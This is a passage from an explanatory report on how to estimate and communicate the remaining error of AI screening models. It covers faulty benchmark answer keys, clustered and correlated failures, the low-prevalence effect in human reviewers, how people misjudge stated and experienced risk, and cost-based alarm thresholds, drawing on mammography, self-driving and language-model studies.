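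The system around the model can change too. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the tested configuration, so operators should retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong even though no single component seems to have failed, and a test of the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

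Users may also write differently from the people who composed the test. People commonly type Indian languages in the Latin alphabet, and Badhe and colleagues report that models perform consistently worse on these messages than on those in the native script, even when they seem to interpret the request correctly. Facts also change after a model is trained, and models often give outdated answers about later events.

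An operator may take years to notice such a change from catastrophes alone. Suppose the screening model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent after an update, which raises the expected number of catastrophes from 1 to 2 a year. Two or more catastrophes in the following year would be weak evidence of the change, because that happens in 26 percent of years even without it.

### Wrong answer keys

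A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 15 older benchmarks that many developers regarded as solved. They gave the questions to several language models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They then corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One arithmetic problem described 14 bags of cookies, but the key listed 2 as the number of bags.

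Two of the benchmarks had similar numbers of errors before this cleaning but very different numbers afterwards:

| Benchmark | Average errors, original | Average errors, cleaned | Error rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 1.6% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 7.7% |

On SVAMP, about three-quarters of the apparent failures were faults in the test. On Winograd WSC, nearly all of them were real.

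Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also hide a model's failures. Once developers know the key has mistakes, they tend to blame the last few percent of errors on it and stop looking. Vendrow and colleagues found that almost every model they tested in January 2025 still made genuine mistakes on simple tasks. Some were systematic: when asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. Their method also misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key, so there may be more faults than they found.

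When hazards are rare, a very small error rate in the key can make the estimate far too high. Suppose testers run the screening model on 100,000 cases from real use, 100 of them hazardous, and the key wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless cases as hazardous. This adds about 100 false hazards. The model raises an alarm on 90 of the real hazards and, at its usual false alarm rate, on 10 of the false ones. It seems to miss 100 of 200 hazards when it actually missed 10 of 100, so the formula predicts 10 catastrophes a year instead of 1.

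The opposite error is more dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose the key's writers overlooked 20 of the 100 real hazards, and the model misses the same 20 because they are hard to see. It also misses 8 of the other 80. The testers see 8 misses in 80 hazards, report a miss rate of 10 percent, and expect 0.8 catastrophes a year. The model actually misses 28 of the 100 hazards, so the operator should expect 2.8 catastrophes a year.

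Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that label errors can concentrate in one subgroup. In a collection of limb X-rays, 92 percent of the images with a fracture were labeled "abnormal," but only 60 percent of those with degenerative joint disease were. A model trained on these labels was worse at detecting joint disease than at detecting abnormalities in general.

### Failures that come in clusters

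Clustering changes how catastrophes are spread over the years but not their expected number, because averages add up the same way whether or not failures are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a faulty update can reach every site on the same day. One failure can also cause others. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system in which errors in one module led to errors in others. Statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data less well.

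Here are three ways the screening model could average 1 catastrophe a year. In the middle column, the variance of the yearly count is twice what independence predicts. In the last column, a flaw causes 10 catastrophes in one year out of ten, and the other nine years have none.

| | Independent | Twice the variance | One flawed year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
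| Chance of a year with none | 37% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of five or more in a year | 0.4% | 3.1% | 10% |
| Chance of five years in a row with none | 0.7% | 3.1% | 59% |

The middle column assumes that the yearly count has a geometric distribution, which is one simple choice with this mean and variance. An operator who could survive one or two catastrophes a year but not five is about eight times as likely to be ruined in the middle column as in the first. A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low average when failures cluster. Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against an average of 1 a year if failures were independent, but in the last column it is the most likely outcome.

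Pan and colleagues found a similar amount of extra variation in records of self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars on public roads in California report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. The study covered 479 disengagements at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, Pan and colleagues fitted a rate of disengagements per mile that changes by a constant percentage each month, then compared the scatter of the monthly counts with the scatter expected if disengagements were independent. The ratio of actual to expected scatter was 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI, but close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox.

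This extra scatter weakened the evidence that Waymo's cars were improving. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by about 2.1 percent a month, or about 40 percent over two years. If disengagements were independent, the standard error of the monthly estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, would be 1.1 percentage points. The fall would then be almost two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which gave 1.6 points. The fall was then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, too few to distinguish it from no change. Cruise and Pony AI had larger falls, which remained clear after the same correction.

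The correction does not explain why the counts varied so much. Pan and colleagues suggest that bad months may cluster, or that the companies may have changed their fleets or routes. They also warn against treating disengagements as crashes, because a car can behave dangerously without leaving autonomous mode.

### Two checks with the same blind spots

A common response to a 10 percent miss rate is to add a second check. If that check also misses 10 percent of hazards, multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the two together should miss only 1 hazard in 100. This is correct only if the second check does as well on the hazards that the first one missed as it does on hazards in general. The correct calculation is

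share missed by both = miss rate of the first check × miss rate of the second check on hazards that the first one missed

If the second check is an identical copy of the first, the last factor is 100 percent and nothing improves.

In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe tested whether multiplying two miss rates predicts how often a person misses the same target twice. Volunteers looked for a letter T among many Ls, and each display appeared twice. When the letters stood out clearly, the share of targets that a volunteer missed both times was almost exactly the product of the two miss rates. When the letters varied in brightness against a noisy background, roughly like a mammogram's, that share was higher than the product, especially for faint targets. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people missed the same target both times in 12.8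 percent of one set of displays, compared with the 6.8 percent expected by chance.

Li and colleagues explain such results by proposing that a searcher cannot find some targets and misses others at random. In the running example, suppose neither check can detect 5 of the 100 hazards, and each check randomly misses about 5.3 percent of the other 95. Each check still has a miss rate of 10 percent, but together they miss 5.3 hazards rather than 1. A third check of the same kind would help very little, because the 5 undetectable hazards would remain.

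The outcome also depends on how the operator combines the two checks. If an alarm from either one counts, misses fall and false alarms rise. If both must raise an alarm, the reverse happens.

| Arrangement | Misses | Expected catastrophes | False alarms | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 1 | 9,990 | $110 million |
| Two independent checks, either alarm counts | 1 | 0.1 | 18,981 | $29 million |
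| Neither can detect 5 of the hazards, either alarm counts | 5.3 | 0.53 | 18,981 | $72 million |
| Identical copy added | 10 | 1 | 9,990 | $110 million |
| Two independent checks, both must raise an alarm | 19 | 1.9 | 999 | $191 million |

These losses exclude the cost of the second check. Requiring two alarms removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the expected number of catastrophes, so at these prices it is worse than having no second check.

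Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right 80 percent of the time, the majority would have been right on more than 99 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

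Choosing better models does not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or architecture. Two of the strongest models may therefore be a poor pair if one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Pan and colleagues similarly conclude that operators of groups of AI agents should not multiply the agents' reliabilities without evidence that their failures are independent.

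### People looking for rare hazards

A human reviewer is a very different check from a model, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that when targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there and become less willing to report an ambiguous shape.

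Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1 percent of all the mammograms, including the inserted ones, showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 inserted mammograms in a single session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

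The two conditions differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in misses, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The result also shows that a test of human reviewers can mislead, because a hospital that used the 50 percent session to predict clinical performance would expect fewer than half the misses that actually occurred.

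Very rare targets may be harder still to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied players of a game who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The hazards in the running example are as rare as this second group. But these frequencies are for each kind of item, and players saw illegal items overall more often.

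Searchers do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from responding too fast, and that searchers caught them when they could correct their last answer. Chen and Howe report that allowing corrections helps in simple searches but not in difficult ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity in a relatively easy task with medical images. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, confirmed the effect in 60 volunteers. They asked the volunteers at intervals whether they were still thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference between rare and common targets.

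Attempts to remove the effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling the searchers whether they had answered correctly worked, but this also increased false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, the pairs did no better than their better member because when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

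In the running example, a person who reviews the cases the model did not flag would see 10 hazards among 89,920 cases, or about 1 in 9,000. A better model would make hazards even rarer among the cases this reviewer sees. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the hazards, 3 remain and the operator should expect 0.3 catastrophes a year. At the 73 percent miss rate for the rarest items in the game, the operator should expect 0.73 a year, far more than the 0.1 calculated by multiplying two miss rates of 10 percent.

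Letting a person review the alarms and dismiss those that look false is more dangerous. Just under 1 percent of the alarms are real hazards, so the reviewer again sees mostly harmless cases. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of the 90 real hazards dismisses 27 of them. With the model's own 10 misses, that makes 37 misses and 3.7 expected catastrophes a year. The extra catastrophes cost $270 million on average, while dismissing false alarms could save at most about $10 million.

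### What makes a second check independent

Second checks can still be useful despite these problems. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's decision. The first reader's decisions led to the detection of 616 cancers, and the second reader's led to another 82, an increase of 13 percent. The second reader also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or between six and seven for each additional cancer.

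The two readers' counts alone cannot show how many cancers both missed. If the readers were equally good and their misses were independent, each would have missed about 13 percent of the cancers, and both would have missed only about 13 out of 711. But the counts omit any cancer that neither reader can see, and only follow-up of the women both readers cleared can reveal it.

The misses that a second check catches may also be the less dangerous ones. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes an English study in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive. If this is typical, adding a second reader reduces deaths by a smaller proportion than it reduces missed cancers.

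When an AI replaces one of two human readers, the sensitivity of each reader alone is not enough to predict how well the pair will do. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI and a group of radiologists had similar sensitivities as first readers, 83.6 and 84.3 percent. After a human second reader made the final decision, sensitivity was 85.2 percent when the AI had read first and 90.7 percent when a radiologist had. The second reader therefore added 1.6 percentage points to the AI's sensitivity and 6.4 to the radiologists'. The comparison is imprecise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from 76 to 91 percent.

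Checks are more likely to be independent when they differ in what could make them fail:

- The second checker should decide before seeing the first result. For radiologists this means blinding, which earlier European guidelines recommended for all double reading and the latest ones recommend only for research.
- The second check should use different evidence where possible, such as another sensor, a laboratory test or the original document instead of a summary. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent which adds no new information merely reprocesses what the previous one provided, and may lose details along the way.
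- Two models should come from different developers and have different training data, although the study of correlated errors suggests that even this may leave many shared mistakes.
- The second check should direct attention to cases that the first tends to overlook. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a dot that jumped around the screen did not help people find faint letters, but boxes around every letter reduced the number of targets that people missed repeatedly.

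An operator can also measure independence directly by testing the second check on hazards that the first one missed. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two AI models on cancers missed by a screening programme with two readers. To test human reviewers, the operator can slip known hazards into their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, and include some that the model is known to miss. If reviewers in the running example overlook 4 in 10 of the hazards that the model misses, the operator should expect 0.4 catastrophes a year, whatever the reviewers' miss rate on hazards in general.

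## Why do people misjudge the error that remains?

Decision-makers underestimate the error that remains in a system in some circumstances and overestimate it in others. People who read an error rate often treat it as larger than it is, while people who have used a system for months without a serious failure tend to discount the risk. People can make much larger mistakes with the arithmetic, because many read accuracy as the chance that an alarm is right, or fail to see how a small risk builds up over many cases. Whether the developer writes "90 percent accurate" or "10 percent wrong" seems to matter less.

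### Accuracy or error rate

Attribute framing means describing the same fact in positive or negative terms. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50 percent success rate than when told it had a 50 percent failure rate. If people reacted to AI models the same way, a developer could make a model seem safer by quoting its accuracy instead of its error rate.

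In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, which depended on whether there were more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on 10 of them, always the ones with 40 percent dark cells. Beforehand, 64 students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80 percent were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy.

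The researchers counted mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, in three blocks of five. The AI gave advice during the first two blocks but not the third. In the second block, students who had read "20 percent wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had read nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in the first or third block. Students who had read "80 percent correct" did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, and comparing the two wordings directly in the second block showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.997).

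Vicente and Matute's experiment doesn't support the conclusion in their abstract that emphasising errors reduced reliance on bad advice more than emphasising accuracy did. Emphasising errors did significantly better than giving no information, while emphasising accuracy fell short of significance, but this is not evidence that the first wording is better than the second. With 50 to 60 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

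At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7 percent, which the instructions had rounded to 20.

| What students read | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|
| "20 percent wrong" | 27% |
| "80 percent correct" | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 22% |

All three groups overestimated the AI's error rate on average. The students who had read nothing gave the most accurate estimates, yet they followed the AI's bad advice most often. Knowing the overall error rate is little help to someone who can't tell which outputs are wrong, and in this study all the errors were on one kind of sample.

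Earlier experiments on wording had conflicting results, and later papers describe them differently. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song found no difference between "80 percent accuracy" and "20 percent error rate" in studies published in 2020 and 2023. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) says the 2020 study found that people accepted more advice under the accuracy wording. In both accounts, people who received no performance figure accepted the most advice, so giving any figure made people more careful.

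Hunsicker and colleagues studied a decision closer to a manager's. They asked 468 people to choose one of three AI systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One system was 95 percent accurate but completely opaque, one was 75 percent accurate and fully transparent, and one was in between on both. Some participants saw accuracy rates and others saw the matching error rates. The wording had no significant effect on which system they chose, but people who had seen accuracy rates afterwards rated the system's competence and their trust in it higher, by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

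*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle Collaboration* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of describing a simulated car's reliability in terms of success rather than failure. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 30 participants and used phrases such as "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure instead of percentages. The car's actual reliability mattered far more. When 100, 75 or 50 percent of its suggestions were right, participants followed 100, 76 or 52 percent of them. Participants could see the intersection ahead, so they could reject bad suggestions without knowing the overall rate. People who approve a screening model usually can't check each case this way.

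### How much weight a stated error rate gets

An expected loss weights each cost by its probability, but people who choose between gambles behave as if they used different weights. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes this with a probability weighting function. The function turns the stated probability of an outcome, p, into a decision weight, w(p), which is how much the outcome counts in the choice. A common form is

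w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Researchers estimate γ, a number between 0 and 1, from people's choices. If γ is 1, every weight equals the stated probability. If γ is smaller, people give unlikely outcomes more weight than their stated probability and likely outcomes less.

In experiments with 91 and 20 participants, Kamada and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve on which a stated 90 percent counts as roughly 81 percent. If the chance of success counts as 81 percent, the chance of failure counts as the remaining 19, nearly twice the true figure. In the formula above, a γ of about 0.75 produces the same result, along with these other weights:

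| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

The decision weights for 10 and 90 percent do not add up to 100 percent, so the weight of an error depends slightly on whether one calculates it from the error rate or the accuracy. Either way, the error counts for more than it should. Decision weights describe choices rather than beliefs, so someone can know that a model is right 90 percent of the time and still choose as if it were right 81 percent of the time.

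Curves like this are a poor guide to catastrophes. Researchers usually fit them to gambles for small sums, where nobody risks $100 million or an irreversible injury. The probabilities in those gambles are also much higher than those in a safety decision. In the running example, a single case has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. Extending the curve that far would give a weight of about 1 in 5,600. But Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, and a smooth curve can't describe both reactions.

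People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) cites a study by Barilli and colleagues in which people rated risks on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. In the running example, a ninefold increase in the chance that a miss becomes a catastrophe, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, would raise the expected loss from $110 million to $910 million a year. Someone who judged the two situations by feel might consider them nearly the same.

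### What people learn from using a system

People learn about a system's errors from using it as well as from reported error rates, and experience tends to produce the opposite mistake.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments that compare two ways of learning about a gamble. Some participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others click two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click shows a random outcome from that button's gamble. They then choose one button to play for real.

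Suppose people must choose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse because its expected loss is 3.2. Most people who read the probabilities take the certain loss, as if the 10 percent chance were larger than it is, while most who learn by clicking to sample outcomes take the gamble, as if the chance were smaller. Hertwig and colleagues reported this contrast in 2004. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found that the two groups' choices differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, and by 7 points when both were risky.

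People misjudge the remaining error partly because many of them never see the rare event. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48 percent chance of seeing no loss. Similarly, if 100 hospitals each run the screening model on 10,000 cases a year, each should expect 0.1 catastrophes. In a typical year, about 90 hospitals will have none, and the other 10 or so will have at least one, which is ten or more times the expected number. The average across all the hospitals will be about right, but any manager who judges by one hospital's record for a single year will be wrong, and about nine in ten will think the model is safer than it is.

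An employee who works with the screening model sees even less of the risk that matters. Here is what 1,000 cases would show:

| Event | Average number in 1,000 cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 100 | almost 0 |
| Hazard that the model catches | 0.9 | 41% |
| Hazard that the model misses | 0.1 | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 99% |

The employee learns that alarms are a nuisance. About four in ten such employees would never see a true alarm, let alone a missed hazard. Reviewers also miss rare targets even when they are looking for them.

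Experience can also outweigh a published accuracy figure. In a study by Yin and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people used a model's advice to predict whether someone would want to see a date again. Without any accuracy figure, people agreed with the model in about 75 percent of their final decisions. A stated accuracy of 60 or 70 percent did not change this, and 90 or 95 percent raised it only to about 80 percent. Halfway through, participants saw how accurate the model had been on their own cases, and after that the stated figure no longer had an effect.

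People find a perfect record especially persuasive. In the driving simulator, one participant whose car had never made a bad suggestion told Li and colleagues that she had virtually stopped watching her surroundings in the last few trials. Each participant had only 16 trials, and a system that is right 95 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of getting through 16 trials without an error.

Seeing a failure can have the reverse effect. He and colleagues cite studies by Dzindolet, Dietvorst and others in which people stopped relying on a system after seeing it make a mistake. Hertwig and Wulff describe both reactions at a national scale. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans came to ignore them because nothing followed. But South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster than most countries, probably because its government had badly mishandled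 a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

Evidence that people overestimate a stated error is consistent with evidence that they underestimate a rare one, since the same operator could be too cautious after reading "10 percent wrong" and too relaxed after a year without a catastrophe. Hertwig and Wulff report that people respond differently to risks they read about and risks they learn from experience, in medical judgments and financial decisions as well as in gambles, but they caution that how people weight rare events does not explain all of these differences.

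### Reading accuracy as the chance that an alarm is right

Suppose the screening model, which is 90 percent accurate, raises an alarm. The chance that the case is hazardous is the model's precision, 0.9 percent, because harmless cases are so much more common. A manager who knows only the model's accuracy would naturally guess 90 percent. Ignoring how common the event is in this way is called base-rate neglect.

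Trained people make this mistake too. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely a person who tested positive for a disease was to have it. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test had a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If the test catches every case, then of 1,000 people, the 1 with the disease and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is about 2 percent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 percent.

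The same misreading that makes people trust the alarms too much also makes them overestimate the danger in cases the model clears. Only about 1 in 9,000 cases cleared by the 90 percent accurate model is hazardous, but a manager might think the chance is 10 percent, which overestimates the risk by a factor of about 900.

Even with the corrected figure, the cleared cases are not safe to ignore. If a missed hazard costs $10 million on average, a 1 in 9,000 chance of one is an expected loss of about $1,100 per case. Checking a cleared case by hand for $1,000 would be just worth the money if the check never missed anything.

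### Risk that builds up over many cases

People often know the risk of one exposure but misjudge the accumulated risk of many. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, cite earlier research finding that people underestimate accumulated risk on average. The average may combine two groups, one that underestimates it severely and another that overestimates it slightly.

In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked website visitors to estimate the chance that at least one person in a local gathering was infected, and compared the answers with estimates based on local infection rates. The 4,841 people who took the quiz tended to overestimate the risk in a group of 20 and underestimate it in groups of 100 and 1,000. Averaged over all the group sizes, their estimates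 were only 2.5 percentage points too low.

Participants' answers did not rise steeply enough as the groups grew. If 1 percent of people are infected, for example, the chance of at least one infection is 18 percent in a group of 20, 63 percent in a group of 100 and almost 100 percent in a group of 1,000. Nobody can overestimate a risk of almost 100 percent, so Sinclair and colleagues also looked at 501 people for whom the true risk in the largest group was 90 percent or less. These people still underestimated that risk by an average of 8 percentage points. The quiz's slider started at 50 percent, which may have contributed by pulling answers towards the middle.

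An operator of the screening model who had the same tendency would overestimate the 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in a pilot of 1,000 cases and underestimate the 63 percent chance in a full year.

People often add up separate risks, which overstates the chance that at least one of the events will happen. Fansher and colleagues told participants in their experiment that if 4 percent of a community is infected, a dinner for 10 has a 40 percent risk. If the infections are independent, the chance that at least one guest is infected is 1 − 0.96^10, or 34 percent. Multiplying 10 by 4 percent gives the expected number of infected guests, 0.4. The gap is small here, but for 50 guests the sum is 200 percent, which is impossible, and the true chance is 87 percent.

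### Which ways of presenting error work?

The best-supported method is to use what psychologists call natural frequencies, which are counts that all come from one group of cases. For the screening model, one could write: "Of 100,000 cases, 100 are hazardous, and the model raises an alarm on 90 of them. It also raises an alarm on 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless cases." A reader who wants to know what share of alarms are real can compare the 90 real alarms with the total of 10,080. To get the same answer from percentages, the reader has to combine a base rate of 0.1 percent, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

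McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 226 results from 35 articles on problems of this kind. On average, about 4 percent of people solved them when the problem used percentages and about 24 percent when it used natural frequencies. Since about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, it is safer to print the precision than to expect readers to work it out. Natural frequencies help because the counts already include the base rate, so changing "10 percent wrong" to "10 of 100 wrong" would not have the same benefit.

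There is also some evidence that general warnings help. In a second experiment with 198 people, Vicente and Matute found that a message about possible errors and biases in AI made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In a third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who had AI help still made more errors than people who worked without it, so a warning can't replace a model that makes fewer errors.

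Analogies have done less well. In a study by He and colleagues, 281 people approved or rejected loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model described as 75 percent accurate. Some participants also read that the model was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, a COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains. The analogies did not help people follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A second study, in which each of 248 people saw several analogies, had the same result.

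Participants in the loan studies relied on the model too little. He et al. suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, since 20 people who did the task without help in a pilot were right only 43 percent of the time. If so, explaining the model's accuracy more clearly would not be enough, because people would also need to know how often they themselves are wrong.

Pictures can make a very small risk easier to grasp. In an earlier study by Fansher and colleagues, people who saw the risk of serious vaccine side effects as one dot among a million became much less worried about the vaccine. Pictures of accumulated risk have had less consistent effects. The day before Thanksgiving in 2020, the researchers showed people the 40 percent figure for a dinner of 10, either in a plain bar graph or in a series of step-by-step pictures. Others read a personal story about a serious case of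 COVID-19, with or without the graph. Among the 532 people who planned to eat with others, the plain graph slightly reduced concern, although their estimates of the risk went up. The story raised concern the most. The step-by-step pictures did somewhat better than the plain graph, but the difference was not significant under the researchers' strict threshold. In a follow-up a few weeks later, the groups did not differ significantly in their concern or whether they had changed their plans.

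Feedback on people's own estimates looks more promising. After Sinclair and colleagues showed quiz-takers the correct answers, those who had underestimated the risk rated their willingness to attend gatherings half a point lower, on average, on a five-point scale. People who had overestimated it did not become more willing. Those who had been roughly right also became a little more cautious, so the feedback did more than correct mistakes. The study had no control group and did not record what people did afterwards. An operator could try the same method by asking managers how many catastrophes they expect in a year, then showing them the calculation.

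## Which measures weigh missed hazards against false alarms?

An operator should first ask for the base rate expected in use, and for the miss rate and false alarm rate at the current threshold, the risk score above which the model raises an alarm. These three numbers give the count of each kind of error. To compare the two counts, the operator needs to give each kind of error a weight that reflects how bad it is, and these weights also determine where the threshold should be. Popular summary scores such as F1 have weights built in, and in the running example they give misses far too little weight.

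### A trial that reported both kinds of error

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a good model for such a report. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI selected which mammograms needed two readers instead of one and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

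| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The researchers learned about misses from the interval cancer rates in the last row. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, those rates work out to 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. The sensitivities then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Accuracy would have obscured this difference, because it was about 98.4 percent with AI and 98.3 percent without.

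Screening with AI looks better when judged by sensitivity than by the number of missed cancers. It found 76 more cancers than screening without AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. That reduction could be due to chance, but the trial's main question was whether AI raised the rate of these cancers by more than 20 percent, and the result was enough to show that it did not. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. The cancers that did surface matter more for estimating serious failures. Of these, 38 with AI and 48 without were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced.

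The trial measured the false alarm rate much more precisely than the miss rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity with AI is almost 8 percentage points wide, compared with 0.2 points for specificity. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They simulated models that predict suicide attempts, using records of 3 million patients, and found that the reliability of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of events, while that of a specificity estimate depends on the number of non-events. A test set of 100,000 cases can therefore give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if only 100 of them are hazardous.

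### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose that a model gives a case a probability p of being hazardous. If the operator raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_miss)

In the running example, a false alarm costs $1,000 and a miss costs $10 million on average, so the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 10,001,000, or about 1 in 10,000. This assumes a correct alarm costs nothing. If it also costs $1,000 to handle, the threshold is exactly 1 in 10,000.

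Doctors often start with a risk threshold they find acceptable and infer from it how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The 10 percent threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent a doctor accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, and at 40 percent 1.5.

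Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences not about health, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no predictions used accuracy.

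### Why flagging every case beats the 90 percent model

The base rate in the running example is 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold. Someone who knows only that a case came from this population should therefore raise an alarm. Raising an alarm for every case costs $99.9 million a year, compared with $110 million for the model with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity.

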